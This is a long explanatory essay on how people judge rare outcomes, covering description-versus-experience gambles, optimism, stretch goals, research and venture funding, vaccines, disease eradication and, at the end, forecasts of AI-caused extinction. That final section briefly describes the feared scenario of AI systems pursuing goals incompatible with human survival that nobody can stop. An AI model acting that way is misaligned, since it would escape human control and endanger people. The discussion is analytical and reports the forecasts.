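People make most decisions without being told the probabilities. A parent can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common combined vaccine, while a doctor may have vaccinated many children and never seen one. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn from experience. In the experiment, 100 students chose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds, while the other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one for a single draw that counted.

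| Choice | Rare outcome | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose the first option after sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

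In every row, the students who sampled acted as though the rare outcome mattered less. They were less willing to pursue an unlikely prize and more willing to risk an unlikely loss. Each cell contains only 25 people, but the differences in all four rows are statistically significant. The full experiment had two more choices, which showed the same tendency, though one of those differences was not significant.

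One explanation is that many students never saw the rare outcome. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. A student who draws seven times has a 48% chance of missing an outcome with a 10% probability and a 93% chance of missing one with a 1% probability. Across the six problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. Those who saw a rare prize at least as often as expected chose the option containing it 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the rest.

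In small samples, more people see a rare event too seldom than too often. The errors still cancel out on average, because those who see it too often are further off. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a prize. About 392 will see the prize once or never, 285 will see it twice, as expected, and 323 will see it more often. The people who act as though the prize were less likely than it is will therefore outnumber those who act as though it were more likely, even if each person reasons correctly from what they saw.

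### Sampling error and weighting

Psychologists disagree about whether small samples explain the whole difference. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that they do, according to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). If so, people need more information about rare events but have no special bias in how they use experience. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting.

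*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) is the largest test, combining the original data on more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices made after reading the odds differed from choices made after sampling them by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and about 7.5 when they chose between two gambles. The typical gap is therefore much smaller than the 36-point average found in 2004.

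Sampling error explains much of the gap. When people chose when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. To look for other causes, Wulff and colleagues picked out trials in which the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities (between 9% and 11% for an outcome with a 10% probability). A gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough of these trials. But these were only 690 trials from a much larger collection, and people may not have remembered the samples accurately.

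It is much less clear that people underweight the frequencies they have seen. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses that found underweighting and 14 that found overweighting. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues report in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the gap reverses once they control for sampling biases. The results depend partly on the type of choice, and underweighting is more likely when one option is a sure amount.

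People who learn from samples may not use probabilities at all, and may instead average what each option has paid so far and choose the one with the higher average. In the combined data, a median of 66% of choices fitted this rule when people had seen every possible outcome, and 89% when they had missed one. The rule works well with a good sample but fails badly when the sample omits a rare outcome large enough to reverse the decision, such as a disaster that has not happened yet.

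### Mistakes about risk or mistakes about arithmetic

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, questions whether the weighting of stated odds has much to do with risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes, with the participant receiving the contents of one box chosen at random. In one lottery, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. He then asked participants to value a riskless "mirror" of the same lottery, which pays the average of all the boxes. This mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

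The 184 participants in the main experiment made much the same errors about mirrors as about lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and the pattern for gains and losses was about 97% as strong as in the lotteries. People who made large errors about lotteries also tended to make them about mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62 for errors in the predicted direction. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of combining many payments into a single value.

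The conclusion affects how an adviser should respond to people's reactions to unlikely disasters. If someone truly dislikes a small risk more than its expected loss suggests, the adviser has some reason to respect that. If they have miscalculated, the adviser should show them the calculation.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, dispute the evidence. They point out that 75% of the participants made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions, and argue that these participants drove the similarity in how people valued lotteries and mirrors. Someone who thinks a mirror is a lottery would be expected to value it like one. The same participants frequently gave answers that are wrong on any theory, such as valuing a smaller chance of a prize above a larger chance of it, and did so 5 to 10 times as often as people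 in earlier studies. The blog Data Colada adds that Oprea does not explain how complexity would produce this pattern of errors.

In his reply, Oprea argues that the critics rely too heavily on median answers and overestimate how confused the participants were. He reports that the full range of answers looks similar among participants who passed the checks, and that their errors still skew in the direction prospect theory predicts. A new experiment with instructions that nearly everyone understands would be more persuasive than further analysis of the same answers.

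Neither side denies that people who read a description of a lottery tend to overvalue small chances. They disagree about the cause. Their dispute has little bearing on very rare events, because the smallest probability in Oprea's lotteries was 10%.

### Whether expecting success helps

Optimism could improve the chance of success by making people try harder or for longer. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) first asked when people recommend optimism. Participants recommended more of it to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making one. They also expected optimism to help more when a person's actions had a large influence on the result. The same advice would suit James's climber.

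They then tested whether optimism helps as much as people expect. They led some participants to be more optimistic than others about a task, then compared the participants' performance with other people's predictions. The more optimistic participants persisted longer, but optimism improved their performance less than predicted. In further experiments, people overestimated the link between optimism and performance even when nobody had drawn their attention to optimism.

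Greater persistence can have little effect on success because of the nature of the problem. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, and optimism leads someone to make 12 attempts instead of 10. Their chance of solving the problem rises from 18% to 21.5%. If they keep using a method that cannot work, the extra attempts add nothing. Optimism is more useful when a person would otherwise stop just before the attempts most likely to succeed, but few people know when they are in that position.

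Expecting success is different from daydreaming about it. The psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed 83 German graduates who were looking for work. Two years later, those who had expected to find a job had done better, while those who had often fantasised about finding one had received fewer offers and earned less. The study is evidence against the idea that picturing success is enough, but it doesn't show that confidence got anybody a job, because the graduates' expectations may simply have reflected their qualifications.

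### Mental contrasting

Oettingen developed mental contrasting to connect a wish with the work it requires. A person imagines achieving a goal and then the main obstacle to it. Many trials add a plan of the form "if this obstacle arises, I will do that". Someone who wants to finish a course might decide that if she gets home too tired to study, she will do one exercise before dinner.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Guoxia Wang, Yi Wang and Xiaosong Gai combined 24 comparisons covering 15,907 participants. It found that the two steps together improved goal attainment by 0.34 standard deviations on average, so the typical person who used the method did better than about 63% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when an experimenter worked with participants (0.47) than when participants only followed written instructions (0.28). Personal contact may make the exercise work better or make people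 more eager to report progress.

Large trials in online education had less encouraging results. In 2017, René Kizilcec and Geoffrey Cohen reported two randomised experiments with 17,963 learners. The exercise made learners in individualist countries, such as the United States, 32% more likely to complete the course in the first experiment and 15% more likely in the second, but it made no difference to learners in collectivist countries, such as India and China. It helped with predictable obstacles that the learner could overcome, such as everyday family obligations, but not with a lack of time or poor internet access.

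Kizilcec and a larger team then tested short psychological exercises on about 250,000 students in 247 courses. The exercises meant to help students manage their own work increased activity in the first few weeks but did not raise completion rates. The team concluded that using such methods across many different courses can reduce their average effect by a factor of ten. An exercise that works in one course may therefore have almost no effect in another.

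In Oettingen's experiments, mental contrasting also strengthened commitment when people had high expectations of success and weakened it when they had low ones. This helps someone choosing among several goals, because it directs effort to the ones they can reach. But a person with a 2% chance at something extremely valuable may give it up for the wrong reason, because the exercise draws attention to whether the goal is achievable, not to whether the attempt has a positive expected value. Such a person could apply the exercise to the next stage instead. A researcher who doubts she will ever cure a disease may still have good reason to expect to finish this month's experiment.

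### Very hard goals

Hard goals often improve performance on ordinary tasks. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed decades of experiments and reported that specific, difficult goals raised performance by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations compared with telling people to do their best. They also found that the benefit stops when people reach the limit of their ability or lose their commitment. Both are likely with a goal that almost nobody reaches.

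Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments for *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*. They assigned participants either a moderate goal or a very hard one and had them manage a simulated company. An aggressive strategy could bankrupt the company, a risk that is missing from many experiments on goals.

The very hard goals did not improve average performance. They helped a few participants do extremely well, but many others abandoned the assigned goal and set a lower one, or focused on survival when they faced bankruptcy. Results varied more between companies, and a few successes pulled the average above the typical result. Participants who were far behind their goal also became more willing to take risks, so the companies performed worse for the amount of risk they took.

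Whether the wider spread is a drawback depends on what the results are worth. Suppose, in an invented example, that every company with a moderate goal makes a profit of 100, while a tenth of those with a very hard goal make 300 and the rest make 70. The very hard goal lowers the average from 100 to 93, so an investor who owns all the companies should prefer the moderate goal. But if a company's research is useful only when the company earns at least 250, the moderate goal gives no chance of success and the very hard one gives 10%. A person with an unlikely goal is often in the second situation. The experiment still gives a reason for caution, because a person who abandons the goal halfway has spent time and effort on it and loses most of the chance of an exceptional result.

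A simulation also cannot show what happens when people choose a very hard goal for themselves. Participants lose very little when they drop a goal that a researcher gave them, while someone who has spent ten years on a cause may keep pursuing it for too long.

### From the laboratory to events that happen once

Small stakes are the most obvious, though perhaps not the most important, reason to doubt that these results apply to serious decisions. Kahneman and Tversky's 5,000 pounds was more than a month and a half's income for a typical Israeli family, but the choices were hypothetical. Hertwig and colleagues used real money, but their largest prize was worth 64 cents. In 1991 Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran experiments in Beijing, where they could afford to pay students about three times their monthly income in a single session, although the students could not lose their savings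 or their lives. The students still overvalued small chances of winning, but less when the prizes were large.

Real decisions also lack the known odds that make laboratory results easy to interpret. Researchers can identify overweighting in an experiment because they set the true probability. Nobody knows that probability for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. A person who acts as though a stated 1% risk were 5% may be overweighting it, or may suspect that the estimate is wrong.

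Experience is little help in judging rare, severe events. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of not happening for ten years. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe warnings and personal experience as powerful but imperfect ways to learn about risks such as pandemics and climate change. People often read an alarming estimate once and then live through many quiet years, and the experiments do not establish whether the estimate or the experience influences them more after a decade.

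Most experiments on choice and optimism also last an hour or so, while an unlikely undertaking can take half a career. Optimism that barely improves a test score might keep someone working through years of rejection, or on a method they should have dropped. Researchers cannot easily test this with random assignment, because they cannot keep one group of scientists optimistic and another pessimistic for twenty years.

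## The record of unlikely undertakings: research, investment, vaccines and eradication

Past undertakings are evidence about efforts that last for years, but people remember the successes much better than the failures. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell a typical story. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH urged him to drop it, but he put nearly all his effort into it. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and the reviewers who renewed his grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

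The story shows that experts can be wrong about a long shot, but not how often they are. Suppose 1,000 scientists each stake their laboratory on an idea with a 1% chance of success. About ten will succeed and tell the story. The other 990 will lose their funding, and few people will hear of them. Anyone who listens only to the ten will conclude that ignoring reviewers is a good strategy. This mistake is called survivorship bias, and avoiding it requires a list of every attempt, including the failures. Venture investors and research funders come close to having such a list because they keep track of everything they fund.

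### Venture investment

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, many of which will lose them money. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), by the economists William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, examines American start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, released figures in 2016 on about 7,000 investments made from 1985 to 2014. Correlation Ventures, a venture firm, counted the results of 21,640 financings from 2004 to 2013.

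| Record | Lost money | Large successes | Share of all proceeds from large successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kerr and colleagues | 55% | 6% returned more than 5 times the investment | about half |
| Horsley Bridge | about half | 6% returned at least 10 times the investment | about 60% |
| Correlation Ventures | 65% | 4% returned at least 10 times the investment | – |

Investors have trouble predicting which companies will be large successes. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one venture firm gave companies when they first invested in them. The correlation between those scores and the companies' eventual results was only about 0.1.

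Even these records leave out many failures, because they begin only when an investor agrees to fund a company, and most founders who ask for venture money never get it. Someone with only an idea for a company should therefore expect a lower than 6% chance of a large success.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

Azoulay and colleagues compared two ways of funding biologists. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, funds people rather than projects. It usually funds them for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. An investigator whose appointment ends gets two more years of funding, so they have time to find other money without closing the laboratory.

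Because HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated how likely HHMI was to appoint each scientist from earlier publications, funding and personal details, then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled its appointees. They dropped scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any fixed difference in talent would cancel out.

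By this method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% of papers by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. The investigators also moved into newer topics. The gap took four or five years to appear, so a funder that judged both groups after three years would have seen little reason to prefer the longer grants.

HHMI investigators also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that were cited less, relative to other papers of the same year, than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks, and not just that HHMI had chosen better scientists. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who publishes 39% more papers would probably publish more bad ones too, although the two percentages come from different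 methods and are not strictly comparable.

Selection remains the main problem, because the investigators were already producing more in the years just before their appointment, and the judges may have recognised people who were about to do something new. Matching can only correct for what the researchers can measure. The science blog Nintil calls the size of the effect perhaps too good to be true, and doubts that a scheme built around a small elite could expand. Azoulay and colleagues share that second doubt, and note that the investigators had generous budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar. The study is good evidence that talented scientists with secure funding do more exceptional work, but it cannot show that a public funder would get more from the same budget by copying HHMI.

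### Hits-based giving

Some donors reason about charity as venture capitalists reason about companies. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, named this approach hits-based giving in 2016. It ranks grants by expected value, so it is willing to fund a project with a more than 90% chance of failure if a success would be large enough. It also does not require strong evidence or expert agreement, because ideas with both probably have other funders already.

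Open Philanthropy based its case partly on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, and the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for the early research on the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy conceded that these examples might suffer from survivorship bias, but replied that it had not picked them from a huge number of philanthropists. That helps a little, but the Rockefeller Foundation alone has backed a great many projects, and the argument depends on what all of them cost as well as on what the best one achieved. The successes continue to get attention, and *Seven Philanthropic Wins* (Budiman, 2024) describes seven that inspired Open Philanthropy's offices.

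The funder has since become a little more cautious. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current account of the approach, warns that the funder's estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to prefer a safer grant even when the estimates favor a risky one. The successes it lists include early support for the laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and for campaigns that won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. It also lists disappointments, including research on altering mosquitoes to stop malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and grantees' lobbying for pandemic funding, most of which never arrived.

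Lists like these cannot give a success rate. Three hits would be an excellent result from 30 grants but a poor one from 3,000 of the same size. Baker was already a leader in his field before the grant, so he might have achieved some of his results without it. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed counting the hits and misses of large old foundations and comparing them with government programmes that do similar work more cautiously. Such a count would be a much better test than any list of examples.

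The funder has checked its forecasts more systematically than its impact. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed 743 predictions that staff had made about grants, such as whether a group would hire enough people or win a policy change. The average squared gap between forecast and result, known as the Brier score, was 0.217. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and perfect foresight would have scored 0. Events that staff considered at most 10% likely, with an average forecast of 6%, happened 12% of the time. Events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight.

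This is a modest result, and staff usually scored their own predictions. They were somewhat too pessimistic at the low end of the scale, which matters most for hits-based giving. The predictions were also mainly about milestones, which a grantee can reach without doing much good. A forecaster who is right about next year's hiring may still be wrong about whether the project will have a large impact.

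In an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, one of the funder's leaders recalls expecting the best grants to be either very safe or very risky. Experience led him to conclude that high-impact giving is possible at every level of risk. He also regrets moving too slowly on lead poisoning, which had looked promising from the start, a kind of mistake that a count of failed grants would not include.

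Funders who want long shots may also have trouble finding them. Open Philanthropy's *Our Second Chance Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* describes a search through proposals that the NIH had turned down in a competition for unusually bold research. Open Philanthropy's reviewers found many of them fairly conventional and suspected that applicants had tailored their ideas to what they thought a committee would accept. If so, even a complete record of funded projects includes few of the boldest ideas and provides little evidence of how they would have done.

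### What a funder of many projects can afford

A fund that backs 20 start-ups, each with an independent 6% chance of a large success, has a 71% chance of at least one. Each founder has only one company. In 2010, the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found that founders with venture backing received $5.8 million on average when their companies were sold or closed, but almost three-quarters of them received nothing. They calculated that a founder with an ordinary dislike of risk should value the prospect at barely more than zero, compared with a salaried job. An investor and a founder can therefore agree about a company's chances and still be right to make different choices.

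A funder can also spend a little on each project and stop funding those with bad early results. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue that there is almost no other way to learn what a venture is worth when its technology is very new. The founder gives up more than the investor for the same information, because the founder may lose several years on a cancelled company that used 5% of the investor's fund.

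Staged funding suits some goals better than others, and it does little for a goal that gives no sign of success for fifteen years. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as early experiments became cheaper, investors began giving small sums to more start-ups, supervising them less and abandoning them more readily. Money moved towards ideas that a cheap test could confirm or rule out, and a smaller share went to complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less.

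People with only one attempt can still reduce their risk by finding someone else to bear it. Capecchi expected his NIH funding to stop abruptly if his gamble failed. Under HHMI's rules, the same failure would probably have harmed him much less. His method had the same chance of working under either funder, but more scientists can try a method like his if failure does not end their careers.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

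Funding records are more useful for measuring how often attempts succeed than for explaining why. The COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 are a good case for studying what makes success possible, because forecasters published their expectations before anyone knew the outcome. Past experience was discouraging. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Esther Pronker and colleagues estimated in 2013 that a typical vaccine takes almost 11 years to get from laboratory to market and has a 6% chance of getting there.

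The technology behind mRNA vaccines had advanced by 2020. These vaccines give cells the instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus itself. Injected mRNA used to cause severe inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of its chemical building blocks largely prevented this. Other researchers developed tiny droplets of fat that could carry genetic material into cells, and in 2018 American regulators approved the first drug to use them.

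Work on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had identified the spike protein as the best target for a vaccine. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and a vaccine works better if it presents the immune system with the original shape. In 2017 a team including Barney Graham and Jason McLellan reported that two small changes held the MERS spike in that shape. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech made the same changes to the spike of the new virus. Moderna settled its design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

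Advance manufacturing saved more time. In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid for factories and ordered doses before the trials had finished. It backed six vaccines that used three technologies. American regulators authorised three by the end of February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorised the other two. If the government had waited for proof, it would have wasted less money on the failures but received the successful vaccines later.

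Forecasts made that spring and early summer were too pessimistic. Bloomberg's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say* (2020) reported predictions from Good Judgment, a company that combines forecasts from people with good track records. On 18 May its forecasters gave a 51% chance that no vaccine would be widely available before April 2022, though they were much more optimistic a week later. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reported a late-June survey of 28 vaccine experts. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary (2020), they thought a vaccine was unlikely to be available to the general public before autumn 2021, with that summer as the best case. All American adults were eligible for vaccination by 19 April 2021.

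The experts' median estimate was a 40% chance that the first field study would fail to show a benefit, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine, a reduction of about 95%. This is consistent with the estimate, under which success was more likely than failure. The experts were less accurate about timing, since the result came earlier than their best case. By October, with trials well under way, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (2020) rated the chances of a safe and effective vaccine as high.

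Kane and colleagues had warned that the history of vaccines might be a poor guide, because nobody had ever put so much effort into developing one. A 6% chance of success for each vaccine was also less discouraging with more than 100 in development. Nearly all of them relied on the spike protein, so their chances were not independent, but the odds that at least one would succeed were still far higher than the odds for a typical vaccine.

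Optimists about vaccines have also been wrong. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades of well-funded work have not produced an approved vaccine. Vaccine developers had an easier target in 2020, because most people recover from COVID-19, whereas HIV mutates very fast and almost nobody clears it naturally.

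CureVac, a German company, is a closer comparison because it also used mRNA and the stabilised spike. It left the building blocks of its mRNA unmodified, and its vaccine was only 48% effective. This suggests that Karikó and Weissman's discovery mattered a great deal. But CureVac also used a lower dose, partly because unmodified mRNA is harder to tolerate, and tested its vaccine later, against newer variants.

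In the opening-and-readiness model, the pandemic was the opening. It brought money and volunteers, and infections were so common that the trials produced results within months. Some earlier readiness had already lapsed. A team in Texas led by Peter Hotez had developed a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find money to test it in people because interest in coronaviruses had faded.

### Smallpox and malaria

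The World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. It intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia ten years later.

| Condition | Smallpox | Malaria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main tool | One vaccination, which protects for years | Insecticide on the walls of houses, which workers had to renew for years |
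| Finding cases | Nearly every patient has an obvious rash | Many carriers have no symptoms |
| How it spreads | From person to person | Through mosquitoes |
| Resistance | None to the vaccine | Mosquitoes to DDT, parasites to chloroquine |
| After local success | Vaccinated people stay protected | Mosquitoes remain, and the disease can return |
| Main supporters | The United States and the Soviet Union | Mostly the United States, which reduced its support from 1963 |

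Sceptics expected both campaigns to fail. The biologist René Dubos predicted in 1965 that eradication programmes would end up as curiosities on library shelves. Marcelino Candau, WHO's director-general, doubted that smallpox could be eradicated, partly because he thought it would require vaccinating almost everyone. In 1966 WHO's member states approved the larger smallpox budget by only two votes.

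Candau's reason turned out to be wrong. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everybody in an area with an outbreak. His team found the patients and vaccinated the people around them, and the outbreak stopped. Searching for cases and vaccinating their contacts then became central to the campaign. This method was possible because smallpox is easy to recognise and the vaccine works even a few days after exposure. Some of the conditions for success, including this unplanned discovery, appeared only because people had started.

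Sceptics of eradication had good reasons for doubt. Large campaigns have aimed to eradicate at least seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, polio and Guinea worm. Only smallpox is gone. The organisers of the first four campaigns gave up or settled for control, while the campaigns against polio and Guinea worm are close to their goal after about four decades. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right more often than wrong, but would have been wrong about smallpox eradication, one of the greatest successes in medicine.

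Comparing two campaigns cannot establish which condition caused one to succeed and the other to fail. If the campaigns differ in six ways, any of 63 combinations of those differences could explain the result. People also choose which differences to list after learning the outcome, and may leave out those that don't fit it. If malaria had been eradicated, historians might now cite its dependence on mosquitoes as a weakness that the campaign exploited.

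Comparing the smallpox campaign before and after 1967 is more informative. WHO adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, when the virus was no harder to beat than in 1967. But in its early years the campaign had little money, and much of the vaccine was of poor quality. Progress was slow until the campaign had a larger budget, quality checks on the vaccine, a simpler needle and Foege's method. Favourable biology was therefore not enough, but because these changes came at almost the same time, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

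A single success also does not show how likely it was beforehand. The eradication of smallpox is evidence against an earlier estimate of a 5% chance of success, but it does not prove that estimate wrong.

The malaria campaign also shows that a failed attempt can have better or worse results than the failure alone suggests. Thirty-seven countries had eliminated the disease by 1978. In Sri Lanka, cases fell from millions a year before DDT to 17 in 1963. The country then stopped most of its spraying, and more than half a million people caught malaria in 1969. An expected value calculation for such a campaign needs to include values for partial success and for stopping too soon.

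### Planning for very good outcomes

Governments prepare for unlikely disasters much more systematically than for unlikely successes. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, the law professor Arden Rowell calls such successes "wonders", and her examples include an effective COVID-19 vaccine and the end of mosquito-borne diseases. American agencies routinely weigh benefits against costs, but Rowell argues that they tend to leave extremely large benefits out of the analysis, while catastrophes have a growing literature and rules of their own. As a result, governments may unknowingly adopt policies that make wonders less likely.

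Rowell attributes part of the neglect to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about a loss than about an equal gain. Loss aversion cannot be the whole explanation, because people do not neglect every unlikely gain. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments overvalued small chances of winning money. A lottery buyer can read the prize on the ticket, but somebody has to imagine a wonder and argue for it before an agency will count it.

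Building a vaccine factory before the vaccine is known to work can be worthwhile even if the vaccine will probably fail. Suppose the factory costs $1 billion and has no other use, and that having it ready would make a successful vaccine available six months sooner, a benefit worth $100 billion. Building it is then worthwhile if the vaccine has more than a 1% chance of success. If the chance is 10%, a planner who prepares only for the most likely result would not build the factory, and would give up $9 billion in expected value.

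There are good reasons to pay more attention to unlikely disasters than to unlikely successes. A disaster may be permanent, whereas a society that misses a success can often try again. Losing a sum of money also does more harm than gaining the same sum does good. But whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss sometimes depends only on the starting point. An early vaccine was a large gain compared with March 2020, but only a partial escape from disaster compared with a year earlier.

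Planning for the best case is also risky, because the people who predict a great success are often the ones asking for money to pursue it. The malaria campaign's promoters promised that after a few years of heavy spending, the cost would nearly disappear. Many governments planned on that basis, and had too few trained staff and too little money to control the disease when it came back.

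## Forecasts of catastrophe and how far to trust them

Vaccine experts learned within a year that they had been too pessimistic about COVID-19. Forecasts of human extinction are much harder to check, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one.

Most recent forecasts of this kind concern artificial intelligence. Many forecasters fear that companies will build AI systems far more capable than people, that these systems will pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Others worry more about people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that someone assigns to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

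The name became widely known in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed in a post on X. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

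### Current forecasts

Hubinger's figure is one of many. In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the effort to prevent human extinction. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives forecasts from an expert panel and four AI models.

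SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in a filmed interview. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports the estimates of Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks.

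| Forecaster | Date | Event | Time span | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024, published September 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
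| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.3%, 2% and 5% |
| Four AI models (Forecasting Research Institute) | September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% |
| Nate Soares | Reported 2026 | Human extinction | Next decade | Above 50% |
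| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Reported 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported 2026 | Human extinction | A few decades | 10–20% |

These forecasters were not all predicting the same event. The summit survey covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, so its 25% includes the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases. It also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. One attendee thought such a future fairly likely but put extinction itself below 10%. The expert panel considered a catastrophe that most people might survive, and would not have counted a bloodless loss of power.

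The same forecasters can give very different probabilities depending on which catastrophe they are asked about. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. They gave a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction.

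News reports often blur these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 25% chance of human extinction, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his estimate as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Both The Irish Times and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030". If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030 and about a 54% chance by the end of the century.

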